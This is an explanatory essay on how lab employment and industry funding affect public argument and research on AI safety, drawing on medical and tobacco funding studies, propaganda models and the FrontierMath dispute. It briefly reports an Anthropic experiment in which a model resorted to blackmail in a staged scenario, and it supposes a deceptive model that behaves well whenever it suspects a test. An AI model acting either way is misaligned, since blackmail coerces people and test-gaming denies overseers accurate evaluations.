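# How working for an AI lab changes public argument about AI safety and policy

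## What it means to argue about AI from inside a lab

An AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. The labs employ researchers who study the dangers of AI and policy staff who talk to governments about it. Many of these employees also join the public argument over how dangerous AI is, how fast anyone should develop it and what laws should bind the companies that do. They know things that few outsiders know, but they are paid by companies with a stake in the argument.

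### What lab researchers do and where they speak

Several teams at Anthropic do safety research. The alignment team studies the risks of models and ways to keep future ones honest and harmless. The interpretability team studies how language models work internally, and the Frontier Red Team studies what the newest models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Two more teams study how people use AI and how it affects the economy. In early 2026, the company combined those two teams and the red team into the Anthropic Institute, with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

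Policy staff have a different job from researchers. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes that job as telling policymakers and civil society what the company sees at the frontier, but it also involves advocacy. Anthropic's Public Policy team, which is separate from the Institute, handles subjects on which the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and model transparency. On paper, policy staff advance positions while researchers answer questions, but in practice the roles overlap. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", a remark that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

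That remark came from an interview, one of several ways lab employees reach the public. These differ in who takes responsibility for what is said. A paper has its authors' names on it and usually gives enough detail about its method for a specialist to attack it. A personal post has one name and often a disclaimer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes "largely freewheeling" company policies that let top researchers share their views on X. Employees also sign open letters together. More than 1,000 backed a 2026 petition on "pacing the frontier", meaning coordinating to slow AI progress.

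Company statements have no individual author. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk disclosures also help to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is a poor guide to what any particular employee believes. Companies also speak collectively when they give evidence to governments. In its written submission *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic describes its safety work, names six teams that do it, and speaks for all of them.

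Much of the argument happens in private, through internal memos, company chat, closed meetings, shared drafts and confidential briefings of officials. Outsiders usually learn of it through leaks. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on the company's internal Slack messages. Writers such as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, could criticize Anthropic's draft of an AI bill in detail because someone had leaked it.

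An affiliation is any tie that could influence a speaker, or appear to. Salary is the most obvious one, and Curi puts pay packages for the most elite researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Equity, a share in the lab's value, ties a person's savings to its commercial success. People who have never worked for a lab can be affiliated with one through grants or free computing credits. Ties to colleagues are also affiliations, as is privileged access to unreleased models, which a lab can withdraw.

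Many of these ties create a conflict of interest, meaning that the speaker stands to gain or lose depending on what they conclude. A person can have a severe conflict of interest and still reason impeccably.

### Carlsmith's move from a funder to a lab

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written about two weeks before he started the new job, Joe Carlsmith (2025) described how he expected working at an AI lab to affect him. Carlsmith, a writer with a background in philosophy, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk among other causes. At Anthropic he would help write the document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

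At Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith joined and later led a team called Worldview Investigations. The team investigated and documented the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes, especially its beliefs about whether transformative AI would come soon, whether it would then advance fast, how much it would change and whether it would go badly. The team's long public reports included Ajeya Cotra's on when such AI might arrive and Carlsmith's on AI systems that seek power.

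Carlsmith recalls an early meeting where the team decided to write for "a thoughtful interlocutor who didn't trust our staff or advisors". Such a reader should be able to follow the organisation's views on AI, and then either accept them or show the team where it had gone wrong. The model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its estimates of how much good a donation for malaria nets does. Carlsmith and his colleagues knew that most readers would never check their reasoning, but they were betting that making it checkable would improve their own thinking and the wider discussion.

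Open reasoning means publishing the steps behind a conclusion so that a reader who does not trust the author can check them. The reader can test one premise or calculation and adjust their confidence in the rest. The author's employer then matters less, because sceptics can check much of what they would otherwise have to take on trust. It still matters somewhat, because an author with a stake in the conclusion chooses which considerations to include, and readers find a bad step more easily than a missing one.

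Anthropic (2026) argues that effective research on AI's impacts requires close contact with frontier systems, and when it launched the Institute, it advertised its access to information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Lab employees have most to add on claims that rest on such information, but these are also the claims that open reasoning does least to help readers check. Even if an author publishes every step of the argument, readers must take the data on trust unless the company releases it or lets an outsider examine it.

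Carlsmith's long list of concerns about taking the job begins with objections to Anthropic itself. The company might do more harm than good, and people who want to restrain AI development might do better to work on it from outside. The company might also be absorbing too much of the safety field's talent, which could lead to groupthink and less willingness to criticise Anthropic. He replies to all of these objections, with varying confidence. The later concerns on his list bear directly on argument.

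He worried that the job would restrict or distort what he said publicly. He had negotiated terms in advance that left most of his writing unrestricted, but he still expected informal and social pressure, confidential information and a busy schedule to make it harder to speak openly. He added that working at an AI company can change how the public receives and scrutinises a person's views, "including in ways that disincentivize speaking about a subject at all".

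He also worried that the job would distort his views. A company can be an echo chamber, where people absorb the beliefs of those around them. Money could distort his views too, because he might come to depend on his salary or because he would hold equity, which he decided to accept for the time being despite some readers' objections. His precautions were to keep in touch with people who see AI differently and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

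The last concern was that joining Anthropic would suggest he endorsed it more than he did, so he tried to correct that impression in the post itself. He wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had a double-digit probability of destroying the entire future of the human species, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He also disclosed that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it, while speaking only for himself. That review may make some readers suspicious, though they know about it only because he disclosed it.

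### Belief, speech and reception

A tie to a lab may change what a person believes, limit what they say, and change how others hear them. People often fail to distinguish these three effects.

The effect on belief is the hardest to see from outside, because people change their minds for legitimate reasons as well as suspect ones. Carlsmith went to Anthropic partly to learn how frontier development works, and he declined to rule out that what he learned would move him towards his new colleagues' views. If he does move, an observer cannot easily tell whether the cause was learning or influence from his employer. He also chose Anthropic because he already thought better of its attitude to safety than of some competitors', so some of his agreement with the company predates his job there. Researchers studying other industries avoid part of this problem by comparing many studies at once. They check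 for a funding effect, the tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to favour that party more often than other studies do.

Limits on speech restrict what lab employees say without changing what they believe. Some of these limits are contractual. A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to disclose non-public information but still allows them to express opinions. A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, so it restricts opinions too. Other limits are informal and unwritten, such as reluctance to embarrass a colleague or manager.

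Working for a lab can change how an audience receives a person's arguments even if that person's views and freedom to speak stay the same. Readers may discount a claim, which means giving it less weight because of who makes it. Discounting can be reasonable. If lab employees do err in a predictable direction, a reader who ignores the employer is making a mistake. Working for a lab can also make a speaker more credible. Carlsmith notes in passing that Anthropic's warnings about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) may be unusually credible because the company leads the industry, and concludes that it should use its "crying danger" points wisely. Readers may also give extra weight to a statement against interest, a claim that harms its speaker's interests. Employees can affect how the public sees the company, too. Carlsmith's worry about endorsement is that a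 respected critic who joins a company may bring it trust it has not earned.

Suppose a researcher who used to call for a slowdown in AI joins a lab and stops writing about it. The researcher may no longer believe in a slowdown, the company's lawyers may have objected, or the researcher may expect readers to dismiss anything a lab employee writes. Outsiders can't tell which from the silence alone, but each problem needs a different remedy. Giving up equity might help with biased beliefs, but it wouldn't remove a contract's restrictions, and removing those restrictions wouldn't make readers more trusting. Publishing the reasoning behind a position helps with distrust, provided the researcher is willing and allowed to do so.

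### The suspected chain

The worry about reception leads to a larger suspicion. On this account, readers who know of a researcher's tie to a lab doubt the researcher's motives and so discount the argument. The researcher, seeing or expecting this, stops arguing or argues only in private. Fewer outsiders then see the reasoning, so it gets less public scrutiny. Carlsmith's remark about disincentives matches the middle of this sequence, but he was listing risks and did not assert the whole of it. Each step is a separate empirical claim, and the account fails if any of them is false.

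Some people certainly doubt the labs' warnings about AI, but it is less clear whether a writer's tie to a lab causes that doubt. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes commentators who explain the warnings as hype, as a distraction from nearer harms or, most popularly, as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain. Alexander thinks all of these explanations are false. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, blames the doubt on a distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades. If Amodei is right, and he is hardly a neutral judge, some readers would distrust an expert from almost any institution. Researchers could test this fairly by showing people the same text under different employers' names.

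Readers can suspect an author's motives and still find the argument sound, especially if they can check its steps. One commenter on Carlsmith's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk write, accused him of "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job". Another answered that he weighed the objections and replies differently. By the first commenter's count, 16 readers had marked disagreement with the accusation and 3 had marked agreement. That audience knew Carlsmith's work well, so the episode is weak evidence of how strangers would react. To test whether suspicion of an author leads readers to discount the argument, a study would have to measure how far they accept the argument separately from what they think of the author.

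The step from being discounted to falling silent fits Carlsmith's own record least well. His site lists three essays and two talks between 12 November 2025 and 9 April 2026. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) even concerns his work for the company. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), he argued at length that the law should forbid companies to proceed with AI development that endangers humanity unless a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards. This is far more than the law requires of them now.

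Part of that essay is still the old kind of open reasoning, which readers can check without trusting Anthropic. He asks the reader to suppose that extinction is 50% likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if a rival does, and 10% likely if both hold back. Racing looks better if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be the better choice. In that case the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. He made the numbers up for the example, and readers can replace them with their own.

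Other lab employees have also spoken publicly. Curi reports that one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and that several colleagues who stayed endorsed the criticism. These examples don't settle the matter, because published posts can't show what people decided not to write, and Carlsmith joined with a readership and negotiated terms that a junior employee might not get. Where researchers do keep quiet, discounting by readers is only one possible explanation. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which could make colleagues cautious whatever they think of their readers. Researchers may also prefer to argue privately because it works, as it did for the OpenAI employees in Lovely's account. Separating these causes would require asking researchers why they held back, or comparing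 what they published before and after joining.

The final step is that as argument becomes private, claims get fewer public checks. A field corrects its errors by exposing claims to criticism and giving up those that fail. Colleagues inside a lab can criticise a memo, and may be better informed than any outsider, but they share an employer with its author and often hold equity in the company. Much depends on whether private argument replaces public argument or happens alongside it. Both happened at OpenAI at least once, when some researchers openly criticised the pro-AI political group to which the company's president, Greg Brockman, planned to give another $25 million, while colleagues argued over the company's politics on Slack. Outsiders could weigh the public criticism without seeing the Slack messages. The loss is greatest when officials or executives act on an argument that exists only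 in a closed document, because nobody outside can find the mistakes in it.

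## How industry funding shapes research findings

Researchers can look for a funding effect wherever papers name their funders, as reports of clinical trials usually do. They sort the papers by funder and compare the conclusions. They have found the effect in research on tobacco, drinks and medicine, but they disagree about its size and how much of it the money causes.

### Measurements from tobacco, drinks and medicine

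*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 articles, published from 1980 to 1995, that summarised other people's studies. Few of these reviews followed a systematic method, so their authors were fairly free to choose which studies to include. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with tobacco-industry affiliations were "88 times more likely" than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

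The 88 is almost certainly an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that affiliated reviews were 88 times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of unaffiliated reviews had called passive smoking harmless, their odds of doing so would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88 gives almost 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. Affiliated reviews would then be about nine times as likely to reach that conclusion, which is still a very large difference.

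Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues collected 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk for *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007). To guard against their own bias, two of the researchers judged each article's conclusions without seeing its authors, journal or funder, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. Of the 111 articles that declared their funding, 24 were funded entirely by industry and 52 had no industry funding.

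The contrast was sharpest among interventional studies, which mostly gave people a drink or one of its components and measured the response. Katan (2007) reports in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* that none of the 16 interventional studies with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, while 7 of the other 19 did. Across all article types, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high when industry was the only funder. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.27 to 45.73, so the study is good evidence of an effect but not of its size.

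Lesser and colleagues also answered the objection that every scientist is biased in some way. Scientists' pet theories and political views tend to cancel out over time, because some researchers build careers on a theory and others on debunking it, whereas money from a single industry pushes everyone who takes it in the same direction.

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. In 2017, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, updated its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Andreas Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers for it that each compared industry-sponsored studies with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often as other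 studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). These ratios compare probabilities, not odds, so if 60% of independent studies had favourable results, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Lundh's team had only four papers to pool on side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

The pattern persists in more recent and prominent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding.

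### The same drugs under different sponsors

A company might get more favourable results simply because it tests products that work. The studies above can't rule this out, because they mostly compare trials of different products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors.

Oostrom compared trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other but had different funders. She found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. Wyeth, for example, sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival company's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials of the same two drugs with other funding.

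She also found that, as suspected, companies test better drugs and pick weaker ones to compare them with, so raw comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored trials are misleading. But sponsorship still had a large effect when she held the drugs constant. Most of that effect arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and it shrank when she added unpublished trials to the data.

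In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, meaning that researchers must publicly register a trial before they can publish it there. Registration leaves a public record of the trial even if it is never published. The effect of sponsorship was smaller after 2005, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other norms about openness were also changing, so registration may not be the only cause.

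Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring result in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*. The team, which included Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Overall, they found no statistically significant difference between the benefits reported in commercially funded trials and in other trials. They did find a difference in the studies that assessed the risk of a funder influencing a trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting. Trials where that risk was high exaggerated the benefits by 12% on average (confidence interval 3% to 21%). The team had planned this comparison in advance but still called for others to confirm it.

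If they are right, control over a study matters more than who pays for it. Oostrom's larger figure may also partly reflect her choice of field. An article in ProMarket points out that improvement in depression is hard to quantify and that assessing it depends partly on how physicians read a patient's mood.

### How honest studies produce a biased record

Bias can enter before a study begins, through the choice of question. The American tobacco industry's research council claimed in 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, which produced nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of that research was good. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola has similarly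 funded extensive work on the link between inactivity and obesity. Inactivity may well contribute to obesity, but a literature full of such studies draws attention away from sugar.

A sponsor can also choose a weak comparator, the treatment researchers test its product against. Even a fair trial against such a treatment doesn't show whether a drug works better than stronger ones.

The choice of outcome can also shape a study's findings. Twitter (now X) studied its crowd-sourced fact-checking notes by measuring how much engagement with a post fell after a note was attached, but most of the sharing had usually happened by then. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that counting all the sharing, before and after the note, would have led to a very different conclusion.

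Statistical standards can also vary with what a company hopes to find. In one study of its products' benefits for well-being, Meta counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. Meta and outside academics used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of tests, when they studied possible harms around the 2020 US election. One of those studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, a result that missed the stricter standard but would have met the looser one. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so any fault would lie in doing it unevenly.

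Industry funding can also affect whether a finished study is published and how its conclusions are worded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no published Facebook research on failed interventions against hate speech, though the company has surely had some. ProMarket describes a trial in which the maker of the antidepressant sertraline found it no more effective than its rival venlafaxine, but declared it preferable because it had milder side effects. Venlafaxine's makers, in their own research, found their drug significantly more effective. The Cochrane reviewers found that conclusions matched results 17% less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

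Industry scientists often resent suspicion of their work, because they trained at the same universities as their critics and follow the same methods. The Cochrane review supports them on method. Sponsored and unsponsored trials did equally well at assigning patients at random, hiding the assignments from the staff enrolling patients, following patients up and reporting the outcomes they had planned. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Their results were still more favourable, and the reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain why.

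Those checks examine one trial at a time. A trial with a weak comparator can pass all of them, and inspecting published trials won't reveal the ones a company left unpublished. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote both the Cochrane review and the passive-smoking study, complained to Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias. Counting it would be crude, since some of the unexplained gap may come from companies backing better products. But even if individual trials are rigorous, that is no evidence that the published record as a whole is sound.

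### Sharing only the convenient results

Suppose a product is harmful, and 20 honest teams each run a study with an 80% chance of detecting the harm. On average, 16 detect it and four miss it. The manufacturer can then mislead a legislator without saying anything false by sending only those four studies.

Suppose also that a study of a harmless product wrongly finds harm 5% of the time. A study then has a 95% chance of finding no harm if the product is harmless, and a 20% chance if it is harmful. Each study that finds no harm should therefore cut the odds of harm to about a fifth of what they were. A legislator who starts at even odds and takes the four studies for a fair sample will conclude that there is only a 0.2% chance that the product is harmful. If the legislator saw all 20 studies, they would be almost certain that the product is harmful, because each study that finds harm multiplies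 the odds by 16.

Hearing directly from scientists helps, but one or two are not enough. If the legislator also sees two of the 16 studies that found harm, the estimated probability of harm rises to about one in three, and a third study raises it to 89%. The total number of studies is the most useful thing to know. If the manufacturer could find only four reassuring studies out of 20, that alone is strong evidence of harm, because about 19 would have been reassuring if the product were harmless.

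*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this strategy. In the model, scientists choose between two actions, such as an old treatment and a new one. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or worse than A. In each round, every scientist tries the action they currently favour a set number of times and shares the results with colleagues. They then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

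Policy makers in the model do no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists and update in the same way. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' results and passes on only those that happen to favour A. In many runs of the model, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse, even though nobody had falsified any results.

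The model treats the policy makers' beliefs as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's confidence in B changes each round according to

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t),

where Y_S is the pull of the scientists and is greater than 1, and Y_P is the pull of the propagandist and is less than 1. If the two multiply to less than 1, the policy makers drift further from the truth the longer the scientists take to agree.

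Small studies give the propagandist the most material. If B succeeds 55% of the time, a study with 10 attempts will point towards A about 26% of the time, compared with about 13% for 100 attempts and less than 0.1% for 1,000. Adding more scientists does not necessarily help. If policy makers keep listening to the same number of them, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to pass on.

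In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs honest experiments but publishes only the ones that favour A. One big study of 1,000 attempts would probably show that B is better, but the same money could pay for 1,000 studies of one attempt each. B would fail in about 450 of them, and publishing only those would make it look as if B never works.

The policy makers in both versions naively treat the propagandist's evidence like anyone else's. A real official who knew that a company had picked the studies could allow for it. The model shows how much damage selection can do when nobody allows for it, and how little of that damage anyone could detect by checking the studies one by one.

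### Funding researchers who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how an industry can bias a field without changing any researcher's mind. In its example, cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs could be dangerous and wanted to test whether they kept patients alive, which would take years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

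Companies that made heart-rhythm drugs funded researchers like Morganroth, who published prolifically and went on to write textbooks and advise regulators. Another enthusiast, Robert Winkle, began to test the drugs more rigorously after noticing a potentially deadly side effect, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Counting the irregular heartbeats a drug suppressed gradually became the standard way to test it, even among researchers with no industry money. Then in 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

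Morganroth's views did not change after the companies funded him, so he could honestly have said that their money had not influenced him. The companies had found someone whose method already suited them and helped him do more with it.

Holman and Bruner turned this history into a model like the one above, with 20 scientists who use different methods. The company looks for scientists whose methods exaggerate the drug's success rate by more than a set threshold, and pays for them to run extra experiments. From time to time, a newcomer replaces one of the scientists and learns a method from one of the others. Newcomers are more likely to learn from scientists who run more experiments.

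Suppose 20 scientists each run 75 experiments a round, and five of them use a method that makes a company's drug look better than it is. If a newcomer's chance of learning a method equals its share of the experiments, the chance of learning this one is 25%. If the company pays for 100 extra experiments by each of those five, they run 875 of the 2,000 experiments, and the chance rises to about 44%. The newcomer then helps train the next one.

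In the simulations, even modest company funding made the group significantly less likely to conclude, correctly, that patients did better without the drug. The effect depended on scientists using different methods, since a company can't select among researchers who all work the same way. Independent funding made the problem worse when the funder rewarded the most productive scientists, because the company's money had helped to make them productive. A more careful funder would exclude company-funded experiments when measuring productivity.

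AI labs hire people as well as funding them, so they could clearly end up selecting people who already share their views. Carlsmith, for instance, had a good opinion of Anthropic before he worked there. If a lab employed many people like him, its staff could lean towards the company's view without anyone having changed their mind.

### Ties and topics in technology research

Research on technology companies has so far produced more evidence about researchers' ties to the companies than about how those ties affect findings. The Grey Hoodie Project, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, describes the field before ChatGPT and is now mostly of historical interest. It examined whether large technology companies had ever funded computer-science professors at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). Of the 149 professors whose funding history could be determined, 77 (52%) had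 received such funding. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 of 33 when the Abdallas also counted funding during graduate study and any past employment, including internships.

These figures come from four elite departments and leave out the many professors whose websites gave too little information. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, and they stressed that they could not show that the companies intended to influence academics. The companies' motives were much harder to document than the tobacco industry's because no lawsuit had forced the companies to release their internal files.

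Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked a neighbouring field much more thoroughly in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted funding, employment and joint work with company employees, if recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

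About a third of the academic editors who handled the papers also had industry ties, as did about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. After allowing for anonymous reviewers, the team estimated that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. The team assumed that anonymous reviewers resembled the few who gave their names. It also counted a single recent co-authorship as a tie, though many people would consider that much weaker than a salary.

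Papers with industry ties were more common than expected in research on misinformation sharing, where researchers often study why people pass on false headlines. They were scarce in research on how the platforms work. Companies may be steering researchers towards users' behaviour and away from their own products, or they may be supporting researchers who were already interested in users, as in the Holman and Bruner model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

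*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared AI research at companies and universities. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Corporate safety research increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, especially alignment and testing. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

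Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks in everyday use, including misinformation, medical advice, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with these risks, which they call severe neglect. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so most of this neglect is shared across the field. Companies and universities differed most clearly on misinformation, with 8 corporate papers and 53 academic ones after adjusting for shared authorship. On accuracy, which includes models making things up, companies published almost as many papers as universities (24 against 28), despite publishing less than half as many overall.

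Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts catastrophic risk first, but their data don't establish the cause. A lab may study alignment because it has unreleased models to work on, because the work improves its products, or because its researchers believe that misaligned AI is the greatest danger. Whatever the cause, the effect on the wider field could be large, because the companies' papers had about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities' papers.

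### FrontierMath and less visible support

A dispute in January 2025 showed how a lab's money can raise doubts about a measurement even if nobody finds an error in it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score. The public learned only afterwards that OpenAI had helped pay for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

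A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding, apparently because Epoch had signed a confidentiality agreement. Most people had assumed that no AI company could see the problems. The post argued that contributors should have been able to decide whether they wanted to help a lab improve its models. OpenAI's critics soon took up the case, as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

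Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch held back. Epoch also admitted that it should have been more open about the relationship.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers or that the score was wrong. The 50 held-back problems can help check, because a model that had learned the other answers should do noticeably worse on these 50. Still, OpenAI had an advantage over competitors who had never seen the problems, and outsiders could not take it into account until January. Control matters more than payment here, because the score would have raised far fewer doubts if OpenAI had paid for the test without getting access to it.

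Epoch AI now publishes a list of its funders with dates and amounts. The largest recent entry is a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. Such lists are useful but record some kinds of support better than others.

Companies can also support academics who study large models by giving them computing credits instead of cash, since this research needs a lot of computing power. Bak-Coleman and colleagues declared that the university centre to which two of them belong has received funding and cloud-computing credits from Microsoft. Their search of public records would miss many such ties. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

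Donations from lab employees are even harder to trace. An employee who gives away shares, or the proceeds from selling them, may appear on a list of funders under their own name or a foundation's. The company does not choose the recipient, so it has less control than over a corporate grant. But employees are likely to give to groups whose outlook they share, which is also a form of selection. A group that relies on these gifts also benefits when the lab's shares rise. None of the studies above measured how much AI safety research depends on this money.

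### Whether the effect extends to conclusions about AI safety

None of these studies measured a funding effect on conclusions about AI safety either. Strauss and colleagues counted research topics, and Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties to industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their analysis of bias covers only broad topics, and that findings have yet to be compared.

One difficulty in studying how funding affects AI research is deciding which conclusions favour a lab. A drug company wants its drug to work, so a reader can easily tell whether a trial's result favours the company. A paper showing that a model deceives its testers might embarrass the company that built the model, or help that company argue for its own safety research. Researchers would do better to start with claims where the company's interest is clear, such as that a safeguard works or that a model is safe to release.

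Researchers could study funding bias in AI safety research with methods that worked in medicine. As Oostrom did with drugs, they could compare results from a lab's own staff and from outsiders who tested the same model for the same danger. Following Lesser and colleagues, they could have one group judge the papers' conclusions without knowing who wrote them. Unpublished work would be the hardest to include. Oostrom could include unpublished drug trials because regulators, registries and companies had kept records of them, and those trials explained most of the funding effect. Without similar records of labs' safety tests, a comparison of published papers could miss most of the bias.

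## When a speaker's employer is evidence about a claim

A funding effect is an average over many studies, but someone reading a single essay by a lab employee has to decide how much the author's employer should count against that essay. The answer depends largely on whether the author gives reasons or asks readers for trust.

An author's employer matters much more to testimony than to argument. Testimony is a claim that readers accept, if at all, because the author is in a position to know. An argument gives reasons that readers can check. Suppose a lab researcher writes that an unreleased model tried to deceive its testers. This is testimony, because nobody outside the lab can rerun the test. If the researcher then argues that a deceptive model would be hard to catch because it would behave well whenever it suspected a test, readers can assess that reasoning without knowing who wrote it.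 Writing about AI usually mixes testimony and argument, often in one paragraph.

### When the argument makes its author irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, defended judging arguments on their merits in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a man, Arthur, who hears two surprising claims about rocks. Arthur thinks the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and the claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, is 10% likely. Neither speaker gives reasons, so Arthur is right to use what he knows about them.

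Arthur then hears two claims about physics. David backs his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's explanation relies on unsupported steps, so Arthur again gives David's claim a 90% chance of being true and Ernie's 10%. If Barry and Charles then give equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, Barry's fame should hardly matter any more. But if David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David's claim is still far more believable than Ernie's.

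"Screening off" is a term from probability theory. A forecaster studies a satellite picture and predicts rain. Anyone who can read such pictures as well as the forecaster learns nothing more from the prediction once they have seen the picture. The picture screens off the prediction. For an argument and its author, the equivalent is

P(claim is true | argument, author) = P(claim is true | argument).

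By contrast, someone who has heard only the forecast can still learn a lot from the picture, because the forecast leaves most of it out.

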